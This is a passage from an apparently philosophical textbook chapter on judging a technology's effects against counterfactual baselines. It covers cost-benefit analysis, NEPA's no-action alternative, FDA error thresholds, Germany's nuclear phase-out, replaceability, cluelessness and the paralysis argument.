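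The defender rejects the idea that, because acting and not acting are both choices, the regulator can weigh deaths in one row of the table against deaths in the other, one for one. This idea comes from premise 3, not premise 2. Defenders also have to limit which harms count as harms we do, because almost everything we do leads to some harm that nobody could foresee, and without a limit the doctrine would require us to do as little as possible. Even with a limit, the doctrine makes a practical difference. If the drug saved 110 people and killed 100 of the factory's neighbours, premise 3 would imply that the regulator should approve it, but hardly any defender of the doctrine would approve it.

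## Counting a technology's effects against what would happen without it

Both sides of that disagreement need to know how many people the drug would save and how many it would kill. We have assumed so far that the regulator knows these figures. In real cases someone has to estimate them, which means guessing what would happen without the technology.

### How an assessment works

Suppose a city is considering replacing its old diesel buses with electric ones. An economist doing a *cost-benefit analysis* would first list the options, including buying cleaner diesels and running the old buses until they wear out. She would then predict what will happen if the city carries on as it is, and use that as the baseline. Next she would trace the effects of each option. Some are direct, such as less exhaust in the streets. Others are indirect, such as pollution from the power station that supplies electricity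 to charge the buses.

Suppose exhaust from the old buses causes 4 deaths a year, and electric buses would cause 1, through the power station. The electric buses would last 15 years, but the old buses will wear out in five, and the city would then have to buy cleaner diesels, which cause 2 deaths a year. So the electric buses would save 3 lives a year for five years and 1 a year for the next ten, or 25 altogether. Comparing them with the old buses for all 15 years would give 3 × 15 = 45, which is too high.

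The electric buses cost $240 million more than the city would otherwise spend, and they have a 20 percent chance of needing new batteries, which would cost another $50 million. The expected extra cost is $240 million + 0.2 × $50 million = $250 million.

To compare this with the lives saved, economists use the *value of a statistical life*, which they estimate from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $800 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $8 million to prevent one expected death.

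The last step is *discounting*. Money that the city doesn't spend today can earn a return, so economists count a later benefit for less than the same benefit now. At a discount rate r, a benefit B that arrives in t years is worth B / (1 + r)ᵗ today. At 3 percent, the 25 lives are worth about $169 million, well below the $250 million cost. If the economist had wrongly assumed that the old buses would run for another 15 years, she would have arrived at $287 million, which is more than the cost.

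Buying cleaner diesels now would save 2 lives a year for five years, worth about $73 million. If buying them early costs an extra $40 million, it is the best of the three options.

The discount rate matters far more for distant effects. A billion dollars of damage in 50 years counts as $228 million today at 3 percent, but $34 million at 7 percent. US guidance from 2003 told federal agencies to try both rates. Many philosophers accept discounting for money but not for lives, because a death in 50 years is no less bad for the person who dies than a death today.

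### When the world is changing anyway

The mistake about the buses was to treat the present as if it would last, which is easy to do when several things change at once. Germany began closing its nuclear reactors in 2011, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, and between 2010 and 2017 its average wholesale electricity price fell from $70.70 to $41.80 per megawatt-hour. Over the same years, coal got cheaper and Germany more than doubled its capacity for renewable power, so the fall in price doesn't show that closing reactors makes electricity cheaper. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated that prices were on average $1.80 higher than they would have been with the reactors still running.

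People who defend the closures can make the same mistake. Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power* reports that new wind turbines, dams and solar panels produced more than enough electricity to replace the lost nuclear power. If the reactors had stayed open, the new renewable power could have replaced coal and gas instead. A comparison with 2011 leaves this out, so the closures seem to have done no harm.

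The right baseline is the future without the technology (or, in Germany's case, without the closures), which nobody can observe. The designers of AI agents could calculate such a future if they had a perfect simulator, but nobody has one for Germany. If a technology doesn't exist yet, the futures with and without it both have to be forecast.

### "No action" in American law

The US National Environmental Policy Act, which became law in 1970, requires federal agencies to assess the effects of any major action that will significantly affect the environment. Congress originally asked them to describe alternatives to the action but didn't mention doing nothing as one of them. Regulations later required a "no action alternative", and official guidance from 1981 gave the term two meanings. For a new project such as a dam, no action means not building it. For a plan already in force, such as one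 for managing a national forest, it means continuing that plan, because abandoning all management would be a drastic change.

In 2023 Congress wrote the idea into the law itself. The U.S. Code's *Congressional declaration of national environmental policy* and the sections that follow it now require an agency to analyse "any negative environmental impacts of not implementing the proposed agency action". If the Forest Service is considering thinning a forest, for example, it has to report the bigger fires that may follow if it doesn't.

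This is premise 2 in legal form, but it also makes double counting easier. If thinning would prevent a large fire, the agency can count that as a benefit of thinning or as a harm of not thinning, but not both.

The 2023 wording also narrows the options an agency has to study to no action and alternatives that are feasible and "meet the purpose and need of the proposal". If the agency defines the purpose as moving oil by rail, it need not consider a solar farm. The law also requires much less than premise 3, since an agency that has properly described the environmental effects may still choose the more harmful option if it thinks other values matter more.

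#### A railway and the oil it would carry

In 2025 the Supreme Court had to decide how far an agency must trace the effects of a project. A group of Utah counties wanted to build an 88-mile railway to take crude oil from the Uinta Basin towards refineries on the Gulf Coast. According to Howe's *Supreme Court limits scope of environmental review*, the line would quadruple production at Utah's largest oil and gas fields. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency for railways, published an environmental report of more than 3,600 pages and approved the line. An appeals court threw out the approval because the board hadn't looked hard enough at the effects of drilling and refining the oil.

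The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable decisions about how far to trace indirect effects. He added that the board didn't have to study the effects of projects that were "separate in time or place" from the railway and that other companies would start, if anyone did. In his view, demanding courts had led agencies to write longer and longer reports, and as a result fewer projects were finished and those that were finished cost more. An assessment of the law requiring environmental review would have to count these delays and higher costs among the law's effects.

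Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two colleagues reached the same result on narrower grounds. They reasoned that the board had no power to reject a railway because of what other people would do with its cargo, so studying drilling and refining couldn't have changed its decision. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* notes that the ruling reaffirms the Court's 2004 holding that agencies need not analyse effects they have no authority to prevent.

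That is a sensible limit on what the board needs to know. But Congress, which could ban the railway for any reason, would need the fuller count, as would anyone applying premise 3. Without the railway, much of the oil would stay in the ground, so the extra drilling is one of the largest differences between building the railway and not building it. The board also approved the line for its "substantial transportation and economic benefits", and most of the benefits of a railway built to carry oil come from the oil. Counting the income from the extra oil but not the pollution from drilling it would trace the benefits further than the harms.

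### Two ways to be wrong about a drug

A regulator can approve a drug that doesn't work or reject one that does. Clinical trials can't rule out either mistake, because some patients get better or worse by chance. So the regulator has to decide how strong the evidence must be. According to *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023), the test that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally uses gives a useless drug a 2.5 percent chance of passing a trial.

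In a trial of a given size, making it harder for useless drugs to pass also makes it harder for good ones. Suppose that companies submit 200 drugs, of which 100 work and 100 do nothing except poison a few patients. Approving a useless drug kills 100 people. Rejecting a good one leaves 1,000 people to die if the disease is deadly, but only 5 if it is mild. If the trials are large enough to detect 80 percent of the good drugs at the usual threshold, the standard formulas give these results:

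| Chance that a useless drug passes | Useless drugs approved | Good drugs rejected | Deaths if the disease is deadly | Deaths if it is mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 32 | 32,100 | 260 |
| 2.5% | 2.5 | 20 | 20,250 | 350 |
| 25% | 25 | 1.7 | 4,200 | about 2,510 |

For the deadly disease, the usual threshold leads to nearly five times as many deaths as the loosest one, but it isn't strict enough for the mild disease.

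Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat did a similar calculation for real diseases in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019). Their Bayesian method starts with a probability, set before the trial, that the drug works (one half in the example above). They used data on how much death and disability each disease causes to weigh the harm of each mistake, then looked for the threshold with the least expected harm. It was about 24 to 28 percent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and about 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer, which many patients live with for years. By their reckoning, the usual 2.5 percent is too strict for pancreatic cancer by a factor of roughly ten and too loose for prostate cancer by a factor of nearly two.

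#### Doubts about the thresholds

These results depend on how bad each mistake is, which is hard to know. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) quotes a warning from 1994 that the consequences of stopping a trial and recommending a treatment are so uncertain that any values put on them are "rather speculative". A fixed threshold has the same problem. In the example, 2.5 percent is the best threshold only if approving a useless drug does about five times as much harm as rejecting a good one. A regulator who uses it for every disease is therefore also judging how bad each mistake is, perhaps without knowing it.

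A more worrying objection is that a looser threshold might change which drugs companies submit. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference* assumes that companies know more about their drugs than the regulator does, and puts the cost of the final trials at $50 million. With a 2.5 percent chance of approval, a company that knows its drug is useless will pay for the trials only if approval is worth more than $2 billion. With a 25 percent chance, it will pay if approval is worth more than $200 million. So companies might submit several hundred useless drugs instead of the 100 in the example.

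For the deadly disease, each extra useless drug adds an expected 25 deaths at the 25 percent threshold, so companies would have to submit more than 740 useless drugs for every 100 good ones before the loose threshold did worse than the usual one. For the mild disease, extra useless drugs would make a loose threshold even worse than it already is. According to the paper, companies have other reasons not to submit useless drugs, such as lawsuits, damage to their reputation, and insurers who won't pay for a drug that hardly works.

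The regulator could also reduce both mistakes by asking for larger trials. At the usual threshold, the trials in the example would miss 10 good drugs instead of 20 if they had about a third more patients. But recruiting more patients takes time, and in the meantime people with the disease go without the drug. Bayesian trial designs can save some of this time by letting researchers stop as soon as the evidence is clear enough. The FDA issued draft guidance on these designs in 2026. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) explains that companies that want this flexibility must do more work in advance to show how often their design would give a wrong answer.

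The regulator still has reasons of her own to be too strict. Journalists can find the families of people killed by a drug she approved, but when she rejects a drug that would have saved people, nobody can tell which of the patients who died of their disease it would have saved.

### Germany's reactors

Germany had seventeen reactors in 2011. It closed eight that year and had closed ten by the end of 2017. To estimate the effects of the closures, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha needed to know which power plants would have run less if the ten had stayed open. They trained a machine learning program to predict each plant's hourly output from electricity demand, the weather, fuel costs and the other plants available. They then ran it twice for every hour from 2010 to 2017. The first run used the actual demand. In the second, they assumed that the closed reactors would have run at about 80 percent of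 capacity, and subtracted that output from what the other plants had to supply.

The closures took away 53.2 terawatt-hours of nuclear power a year, or 38 percent of the total. Power from hard coal rose by 28.5 terawatt-hours, power from gas by 8.3 and net imports by 10.2. Lignite, a dirtier kind of coal, made up most of the rest. Winters, in *The Unintended Consequences*, puts deaths from power-plant pollution at about 8,550 a year with the closures and 7,407 without them, a difference of more than 1,100.

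Grist reported that Germany would have burned a third less coal if it had kept its reactors. That figure seems to use the wrong baseline. Hard coal plants produced 32 percent more than they would have without the closures, so keeping the reactors would have reduced their output by 24 percent. If we include lignite, the reduction is only about 12 percent.

To turn deaths into money, Jarvis and colleagues valued each one at $7.9 million. They valued a tonne of carbon dioxide at $50.

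| Annual effect of the closures | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Higher operating costs | 1.6 |
| Climate damage | 1.8 |
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Less nuclear waste and accident risk | −0.2 |
| Net cost (the rows differ slightly because of rounding) | 12.2 |

The figure of $0.2 billion may seem very low for avoiding another Fukushima, so Jarvis and colleagues asked how likely an accident would have to be to justify the closures. The closures cost $12 billion a year, or about $250 billion over the 21 years from 2011 to 2032. The highest estimates of Fukushima's cost are around $750 billion. The closures would therefore break even if, without them, an accident that costly had a one-in-three chance of happening in those years.

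They compare this with an estimate that there is a 50 percent chance of an accident that bad somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 percent of the world's reactors. Even using the 60-year figure, Germany's chance of such an accident over 21 years was only about 1 percent. An accident there would therefore have to cost more than thirty times as much as Fukushima for the closures to break even.

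#### How well the count holds up

The total depends heavily on the dollar value assigned to a life. With a value of $3 million instead of $7.9 million, the net cost falls from $12.2 billion to $6.4 billion, although just as many people die. Jarvis and colleagues also estimated the pollution from monitors near the power plants, which put the cost of the deaths at $4.3 billion instead of $8.7 billion. They call the two results consistent, which seems too strong given that one is half the other, though the second method counted only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant. But even with the lower pollution estimate, the lower value of life and a tenfold increase in the cost of nuclear waste and accidents, the closures cost about $3 billion a year.

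These figures come from the working paper. The version published in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* in 2022, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, puts the cost at €3 to €8 billion a year. This whole range is below the original estimate, since $12 billion was worth more than €10 billion in 2017. Deschenes (2022) explains in *Out of phase* that the published version uses data up to 2019 and allows for faster investment in renewables. The conclusion holds even at €3 billion a year, because the closures would still need to prevent an accident with roughly a one-in-ten chance of happening.

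Another count, in WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), puts total deaths at 24,000, but WePlanet is a campaign group, and its count assumes that fossil fuels replaced almost all of the nuclear power.

Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi (2025) estimated in *Nuclear phase-out* what Germany would have emitted if it had kept its reactors open. They compared Germany with a "synthetic Germany", a weighted average of other countries chosen to match its emissions before 2011. Czechia made up 52 percent of it, the Netherlands 31 percent and France 11 percent. After 2011 the real Germany emitted more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than the synthetic one, but the gap narrowed sharply from 2017 and had disappeared by 2023. They attribute the narrowing to Germany's rapid growth in renewables.

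If Germany built those renewables because it was closing its reactors, they count as a benefit of the closures, and the yearly cost shrank over time. But in 2010, before Fukushima, Germany already aimed to get 30 percent of its electricity from renewables by 2020, and after deciding to close the reactors it raised that target to 35 percent. When Jarvis and colleagues assumed that the closures caused the whole increase, their estimate fell only from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. If Germany would have built most of its wind and solar power anyway, then keeping the reactors as well would have made it cleaner than the synthetic Germany, and the closing of the gap doesn't show that the harm ended.

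The synthetic Germany has another weakness. The method works only if the closures didn't affect the comparison countries, yet Jarvis and colleagues found that Germany replaced part of the lost power with imports. Czechia, the Netherlands and France all border Germany. If their power plants burned more fuel to supply Germany, the synthetic Germany's emissions rose too, and the gap looks smaller than it should. Loiacono and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Renuart and Li, who used the same method with different data and found that the extra emissions lasted.

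There is good evidence that closing the reactors early killed people, but much weaker evidence of how many. Jarvis and colleagues also compared only two options. Mark Delucchi, an energy researcher at Berkeley, complained to Grist that everyone already knew coal was worse than nuclear power, and that the important question was how much nuclear power the world should have once it stops using fossil fuels. A government that wanted to end both coal and nuclear power could have closed its coal plants first.

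### If someone else would do it anyway

When the reactors closed, other power plants supplied the electricity instead. Similarly, if a company refuses to sell a harmful product, a rival may sell it instead. *Replaceability* means that if one agent abstains, another will do much the same thing.

Suppose a company is about to launch a weedkiller that will kill 100 people a year for ten years, or 1,000 in total. If it holds back, there is a 90 percent chance that a rival will launch the same weedkiller a year later and sell it for the remaining nine years. The expected number of deaths without the company's product is therefore 0.9 × 9 × 100 = 810, so holding back would prevent 190 deaths on average. If the rival is careless and its version would kill 130 people a year, the expected number of deaths if the company holds back is 0.9 × 9 × 130 = 1,053, which is 53 more than if it launched.

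The same reasoning applies to benefits, since a rival that would have poisoned the same people would also have saved the same crops. A company can't dismiss the deaths as inevitable and still take full credit for the harvest. The same is true of AI developers who point to their competitors. Companies also have an obvious motive to believe that the chance a rival would have replaced them is 90 percent rather than 40.

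A government can ban the weedkiller for every company at once. No rival can then legally replace the lost sales inside the country, so the ban may prevent nearly 1,000 deaths, even though each company could truthfully say that its own decision makes little difference.

#### Franz and Hans

Some philosophers have tried to use the same comparison to decide who did a harm. On one version, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person does a harm if it wouldn't have happened had that person never existed. This goes wrong in a case from Shelly Kagan. A king's younger brother squanders his inheritance and begs for food, the king refuses, and the brother starves. If the king had never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well. By this test the king killed his brother, though he only let him die.

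The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder (2002) showed that the comparison can also go wrong in the opposite direction. In one example, Franz, an SS officer, tortures someone to death. If he had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have tortured the victim in the same way and at the same time. Because the victim would have died anyway, this test implies that Franz merely allowed the death, which is absurd. Howard-Snyder adds that Hans's readiness to take over doesn't make what Franz did any less wrong.

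Franz is a problem for premise 3 too, because it gives him no reason to stay at home if going to work has the same consequences. Consequentialists can reply that Franz had other options, such as helping the prisoner escape, that he couldn't be sure Hans would be as cruel, and that the Gestapo depended on having plenty of men like him. All of this is true of real torturers, but Franz still seems to do something terrible if Howard-Snyder changes the story so that escape is impossible and Hans is certain to do the same.

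Derek Parfit suggested another answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that an act which makes no difference by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. His argument works well for ten companies that all sell the weedkiller when any nine could supply the whole market. It fits Franz's case less well because Hans never touched this victim, so the set would contain only one act of torture.

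It seems better to separate the difference an act makes from the responsibility for it. The difference depends on who else is waiting to do the same thing. Responsibility depends mainly on what the person did, knew and could have refused to do, so Franz is responsible for killing the victim even though the victim would have died anyway.

Judging an act by the difference it makes can conflict with judging it by what the person does. In a well-known example by Bernard Williams, George, an unemployed chemist, can take a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He hates the work, but if he refuses, the job will go to a more enthusiastic chemist who will get the weapons ready sooner. George may well do some good by taking the job and working slowly. But he will also be making weapons he thinks nobody should make, and Williams thought that a theory that considers only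 the difference George makes cannot properly account for that.

George at least has a case, because his replacement would do more harm than he would. Franz doesn't have that excuse, and can say at most that refusing would have been useless. Even if that is true and the prisoner would have gained nothing from a refusal, Franz is still the one who tortured him.

Courts face a simpler version of this problem, and usually ask whether the damage would have happened but for what the defendant did. In 1927 the Wisconsin Supreme Court heard the case of a man whose timber burned after a railway's fire merged with another. Either fire alone would have destroyed the timber. The court still held the railway liable for all of the damage, because otherwise two people who had each started a fire could both avoid paying by blaming the other.

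## Effects that nobody can foresee

The estimates of the effects of Germany's closures cover only a few years and count only deaths that economists can trace to power stations. Premise 1 gives no reason to stop there. Some of the people who died would have had children, who would have had jobs, accidents and children of their own, and so on for as long as there are people. If every effect counts, then nearly all the effects that count in any large decision come too late for economists to trace.

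### Who comes to exist

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit pointed out how easily any of us might never have existed. If your parents had waited a month before conceiving, they would have had a different child. A delay of a few seconds would probably have been enough, because a different sperm would have reached the egg. So anything that shifts people's timetables can change who comes to exist.

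Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), gives the example of stopping to help an old woman across the road. You both get home a little later, and on the way you slightly delay other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. Everything that child goes on to do is then partly an effect of your help.

Technologies affect who is born on a huge scale. Parfit asked how many of us could truly say we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. This makes it hard to say that a technology harms people in the distant future. Suppose waste from the drug factory starts to leak in 300 years and kills people at the age of forty. On the usual account, something harms you only if you would have been better off without it. But without the drug these people would never have existed, so if their lives are worth living, the drug hasn't made them worse off. Parfit called this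 the *non-identity problem*. Premise 3 avoids it if we compare how good the two futures are, whoever lives in them.

### Lenman's objection

The philosopher James Lenman used these facts to argue against premise 3 in "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000). He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim, not knowing that she is a distant ancestor of Hitler. Sparing her may be the kindest thing he ever does, but its effects include the Holocaust. Even knowing this, we couldn't conclude that he should have killed her, since history without her might have been worse.

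MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, a handout for a 2009 ethics course, sets out the argument in steps. Many of the most important acts change who comes to exist, so their foreseeable effects are tiny compared with their unforeseeable ones. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, we can hardly ever tell whether anybody has acted rightly. We couldn't even tell whether Hitler acted wrongly, because the Holocaust also changed who was born afterwards. But we know that he did, so consequentialism must be false.

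Consequentialists who judge acts by their expected consequences can answer that Hitler could expect to kill millions of people, and that this is enough to condemn him. Lenman anticipated this reply and thought that foreseeable consequences give us only a very weak reason when so much else is at stake. Suppose a general planning the D-Day landings has no idea which of two plans would save more lives, and knows only that one of them will leave a dog with a broken leg. It seems almost silly for him to choose between the plans on that basis.

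The handout responds that a human life is no less valuable when other lives are also at stake. An online reply that shares Lenman's title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, likewise argues that high stakes we can't see don't undermine ordinary judgements of expected value. That seems right. The general has no reason to ignore the dog, however trivial it looks beside the war, because it is the only difference between the plans that he knows about.

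### Effects that balance and effects that don't

Greaves agrees with Lenman that we can't tell which acts will turn out best. An act's effects on who comes to exist grow with each generation instead of fading, and its good and bad effects only partly cancel out.

Suppose an act has a foreseen benefit of 10 points and 10,000 unforeseen effects, each equally likely to add or subtract 1 point. The unforeseen effects will typically add up to about 100 points above or below zero, because the typical size of their total grows with the square root of their number. So the act has only about a 54 percent chance of doing more good than harm. But its expected value is still 10 points, since the unforeseen effects average out to zero.

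Greaves calls cases like this *simple*. Helping the old woman might lead to the birth of a dictator in the next century, but so might walking past her, and for every such story about one act there is an equally plausible story about the other. We should therefore give the two stories the same probability, so they cancel out when we compare the acts.

Lenman objected that this relies on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle can lead to contradictions. If you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf, you could put the chance that it is red at one half (if you list red and not red) or at one in ten (if you list ten colours). Greaves replied that this shows only that the principle needs limits. We rely on it when we give a coin an even chance of landing heads,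 and many statisticians rely on it when they interpret medical trials. It seems just as safe to apply it to the stories about the old woman.

In the cases that Greaves calls *complex*, we have some reason to expect one option's remote effects to be better, some reason to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Her main example is a charity that gives out mosquito nets. The nets save young children from malaria, and charity evaluators usually count only that benefit. But the survivors will have children of their own, while parents who expect their children to live may have fewer. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume that they balance.

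Greaves also counts government decisions, such as whether to go to war or raise taxes to pay for schools, as complex. Decisions about major technologies belong in the same group. Someone deciding in 1900 whether to encourage the motor car could have ignored the fact that cars would change who was born, because keeping horses would have affected that just as unpredictably. But they could have predicted that cars would let people live further from their work and help armies move faster. They would have found arguments for and against each of these changes, and had no idea how to weigh them against each other.

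The line between the two kinds of case may not be sharp. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails altogether. Pure examples of simple cases are hard to find. Even helping the old woman might encourage other people to be kind, or make her more confident about crossing busy roads.

#### Deciding without a single estimate

Greaves suggests that in complex cases it may be a mistake to settle on one probability for each outcome. We could instead keep every estimate that the evidence allows. Suppose the defensible estimates of a technology's effect, compared with leaving it undeveloped, range from a loss of 500 lives to a gain of 2,000.

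One rule permits an option unless some other option is better on every estimate, so we may develop the technology or leave it alone. A stricter rule permits an option only if no other option is better on any estimate, so it forbids both, even though we must do one or the other. On a third rule, it is indeterminate whether we may develop the technology. Greaves thinks this rule best captures the discomfort people feel in such cases, but she isn't sure the discomfort is justified. Most people manage to choose a job or a degree, even though those choices have the same structure.

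None of these rules favours leaving the technology undeveloped. Each estimate is of the difference between the future with the technology and the future without it, so someone who can't tell whether developing it would be good also can't tell whether stopping it would be. Critics are usually right that nobody knows where a new technology will lead, but nobody knows how the world would turn out without it either.

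### The paralysis argument

Defenders of the doctrine of doing and allowing may think that all this is a problem only for people who add up consequences. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, try to show that it is worse for the defenders. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Ordinary acts, such as driving to the supermarket for milk, often change who comes to exist.
2. Through these changes, the acts lead to many deaths and prevent many others, far more than anyone can foresee.
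3. If you drive, you cause these deaths. If you sit at home, you merely allow whatever deaths occur.
4. A harm you cause counts for more than a harm you allow, and also for more than a benefit of the same size.
5. So you should stay at home, and in general do as little as possible.

They don't want anyone to follow this advice. They think the conclusion is absurd, and that people who accept the fourth step have to explain how to avoid it.

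For the first step, MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an act has probably altered a conception if it affects the course of 700,000 days in people's lives. A trip to the supermarket may have a fair chance of doing that, because a driver you delay today may live every later day slightly differently. If each delayed driver has 14,000 days left to live, 50 drivers are enough. The estimate looks cautious, because they assume that people have one child each on average, and a life lasts fewer than 30,000 days, so 700,000 days should contain more than 20 conceptions.

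Road accidents illustrate the second step. An average American motorist has three or four in a lifetime, and about 3 in 1,000 accidents are fatal. A person who exists because of your trip therefore has roughly a 1 percent chance of being in a fatal accident, so among a hundred such people you would expect about one. Your trip also prevents accidents, because some people who would have caused them are never born. You have no reason to expect your trip to cause more accidents than it prevents, or fewer.

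For a consequentialist, that would settle the matter. But suppose that one death you cause counts as much as five deaths you allow or prevent. If driving causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000 others, it scores 1,000 − 5 × 1,000 = −4,000. If you stay home and the same numbers die and survive, staying home scores 1,000 − 1,000 = 0. The benefit of getting milk is too small to make up the difference.

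This calculation assumes that preventing a death yourself is no better than letting someone else prevent it. If doing good counted for more than allowing it, that might cancel the extra weight given to doing harm. MacAskill and Mogensen test this with a case in which you have one vial of medicine. You can use it to save one person, or let somebody else use it to save five people you can't reach. You should clearly let the other person save the five, so doing the saving yourself can't matter very much.

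MacAskill and Mogensen offer a thought experiment called the *Dice of Fortuna*. A sealed box contains two enchanted dice. If you shake the box and the dice show less than their average total, somebody's life will be saved. Otherwise, somebody will be killed. You get $1 for shaking it. Most people who think that killing is worse than letting die would say you mustn't shake the box. MacAskill and Mogensen think driving to the supermarket is much the same, with groceries in place of the dollar.

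#### Nye's hermit

Nye (2014), in *Chaos and Constraints*, had already made a similar argument from *butterfly effects*, the large changes that tiny disturbances can cause in systems such as the weather. Even a hermit who leaves his bed only to tend his garden will disturb the air millions of times. Some of these disturbances will eventually lead to deadly storms, and others will prevent them. If lives saved can't make up for lives taken, the hermit seems to have a duty to waste away. Nye thinks this is absurd and concludes that causing harm isn't especially hard to justify.

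MacAskill and Mogensen think chaos theory is a distraction, because small causes can have large effects in other systems too, and chaotic systems can be quite stable on a large scale. They raise the same problem more simply by appealing to changes in who comes to exist.

### Replies to the paralysis argument

Lenman thinks that effects which even an ideally careful person couldn't foresee should ordinarily play no part in judging an act. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that "unforeseeable" can't just mean "very unlikely". Suppose we may ignore any chance of causing a death if it is below some threshold, and the chance that pressing a button will kill one person is just below it. You are about to press it for a small reward when you learn that it might kill a million people instead. Obviously you should think again, even though the probability is the same.

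Greaves's paper suggests a better definition. An effect is unforeseeable if we have no reason to think one option is more likely to lead to it than another. By this definition, the button's victims are foreseeable, while the people who may die because of your trip to the supermarket are not. But MacAskill and Mogensen claimed only that you would cause deaths by driving, not that driving makes deaths more likely. Someone who uses this definition still has to explain why causing a death doesn't matter more when deaths are equally likely either way.

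#### Other people's choices

Most of the harm that follows from your trip comes about through other people's decisions. Quinn and Woollard both suggested that the doctrine of doing and allowing might not apply to some such harms. MacAskill and Mogensen respond with the example of an arms dealer who knows that a dictator will use his weapons to murder civilians. Selling the weapons seems wrong even if the dictator could buy the same ones elsewhere, and the natural explanation is that the dealer would be involved in the murders.

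But the arms dealer knows what his customer is going to do, and the shopper doesn't. So the example shows only that other people's choices don't always clear us of responsibility. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism*, an online response, argues that we use a narrower idea of causing when we decide what to do. We may blame the arms dealer, but we don't think of blaming everyone in the supply chains that made a murder possible.

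However, harm counts even if it is remote or its victims are unknown. Nye imagines a dictator who will shoot five innocent people unless you either shoot one person yourself or press a button. The button sends robots to kill four people chosen from a list of everyone in the world. Not knowing who the four will be would be a ridiculous reason to press it.

#### Risks that don't go up

Another reply is that your trip is fair to everyone in advance. You get your milk, and as far as anybody can tell, every other person is as likely to gain as to lose from the trip's remote effects. MacAskill and Mogensen doubt that this is enough, and cite a case from Frances Kamm. A town could buy an ambulance programmed to run over a pedestrian whenever that is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. Everyone in the town is as likely as anyone else to be a patient or a pedestrian, so the ambulance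 improves everyone's chances of survival. Still, most people think it would be wrong for the town to buy it.

Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, defends a more limited version of the reply. She explores the view that we have a stronger reason not to cause harm than not to allow it, but only when our behaviour increases someone's risk of harm beforehand. The unforeseeable effects of a drive to the supermarket don't increase anyone's risk, so they carry no extra weight. The possibility of hitting a cyclist on the way does carry extra weight, because the drive increases that risk.

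Unruh's view fits the two versions of the drug well. If the 100 who die are patients, the drug lowers each patient's risk, so their deaths get no extra weight. If they are the factory's neighbours, the drug raises their risk, and their deaths still get extra weight.

The dice are harder to judge, because we aren't told who is in danger. If the person saved would be someone already dying and the person killed would be healthy, rolling the dice increases the risk to healthy people, so Unruh can object. But if the dice are as likely to save any given person as to kill them, nobody's risk goes up, and Unruh seems to have no special objection to rolling them for a dollar. She may also have to accept the ambulance if only each person's overall risk matters. These are real problems for her view, but they seem less serious than a duty to sit still until you starve.

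#### Future people and sitting still

Your trip can harm people who would have existed without it, because many of them will share the roads with people it brings into existence. The non-identity problem applies only to the people your trip brings into existence, who can't complain about an act without which they would never have existed. MacAskill and Mogensen think it would take hundreds or thousands of years for your trip to affect who everyone is.

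Someone could also deny that you avoid causing harm by sitting still. Almost any movement would change the future that follows if you stay in your chair, so on Bennett's count of possible movements, you would seem to bring about that future by keeping still. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that this may be true of the whole future but false of each event in it. Suppose that sitting still leads to three deaths, and that every other option leads to two of the three, with each death equally common among these options. Only sitting still leads to all three, but each death would happen on two-thirds of the other options, so by Bennett's count you merely allow each one. They admit that this is hard to grasp. They add that if sitting still isn't the way to cause as little as possible, the best way is probably about as unattractive.

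### Working for the distant future

MacAskill and Mogensen think the best way to escape paralysis is to aim at the remote effects that cause it. The milk is a small benefit set against enormous remote harms, but someone working to prevent a pandemic that could wipe out humanity is pursuing a benefit that may be as large as those harms. If that benefit is large enough, it can justify the harm done along the way, even at five to one. They quote a calculation by Bostrom that reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives.

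But this justifies only acts that serve the distant future. Buying milk is justified if it keeps you alive to work on pandemics, but not if you just want milk. MacAskill and Mogensen accept this, and point out that consequentialism may be equally demanding. Opponents of consequentialism who adopt this solution could therefore no longer object that consequentialism is too demanding.

It also requires them to know which acts make the distant future better, or much better if harm counts five times as much as benefit. Greaves says we can't easily tell this in complex cases. Unruh's reply doesn't depend on such knowledge, which is a good reason to prefer it.

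### Outcomes nobody has thought of

We can't say how likely some outcomes of a new technology are, and other important outcomes may not have occurred to anyone. When engineers adopted chlorofluorocarbons as a safe refrigerant around 1930, nobody had thought that they might damage the ozone layer. Chemists didn't propose this until 1974.

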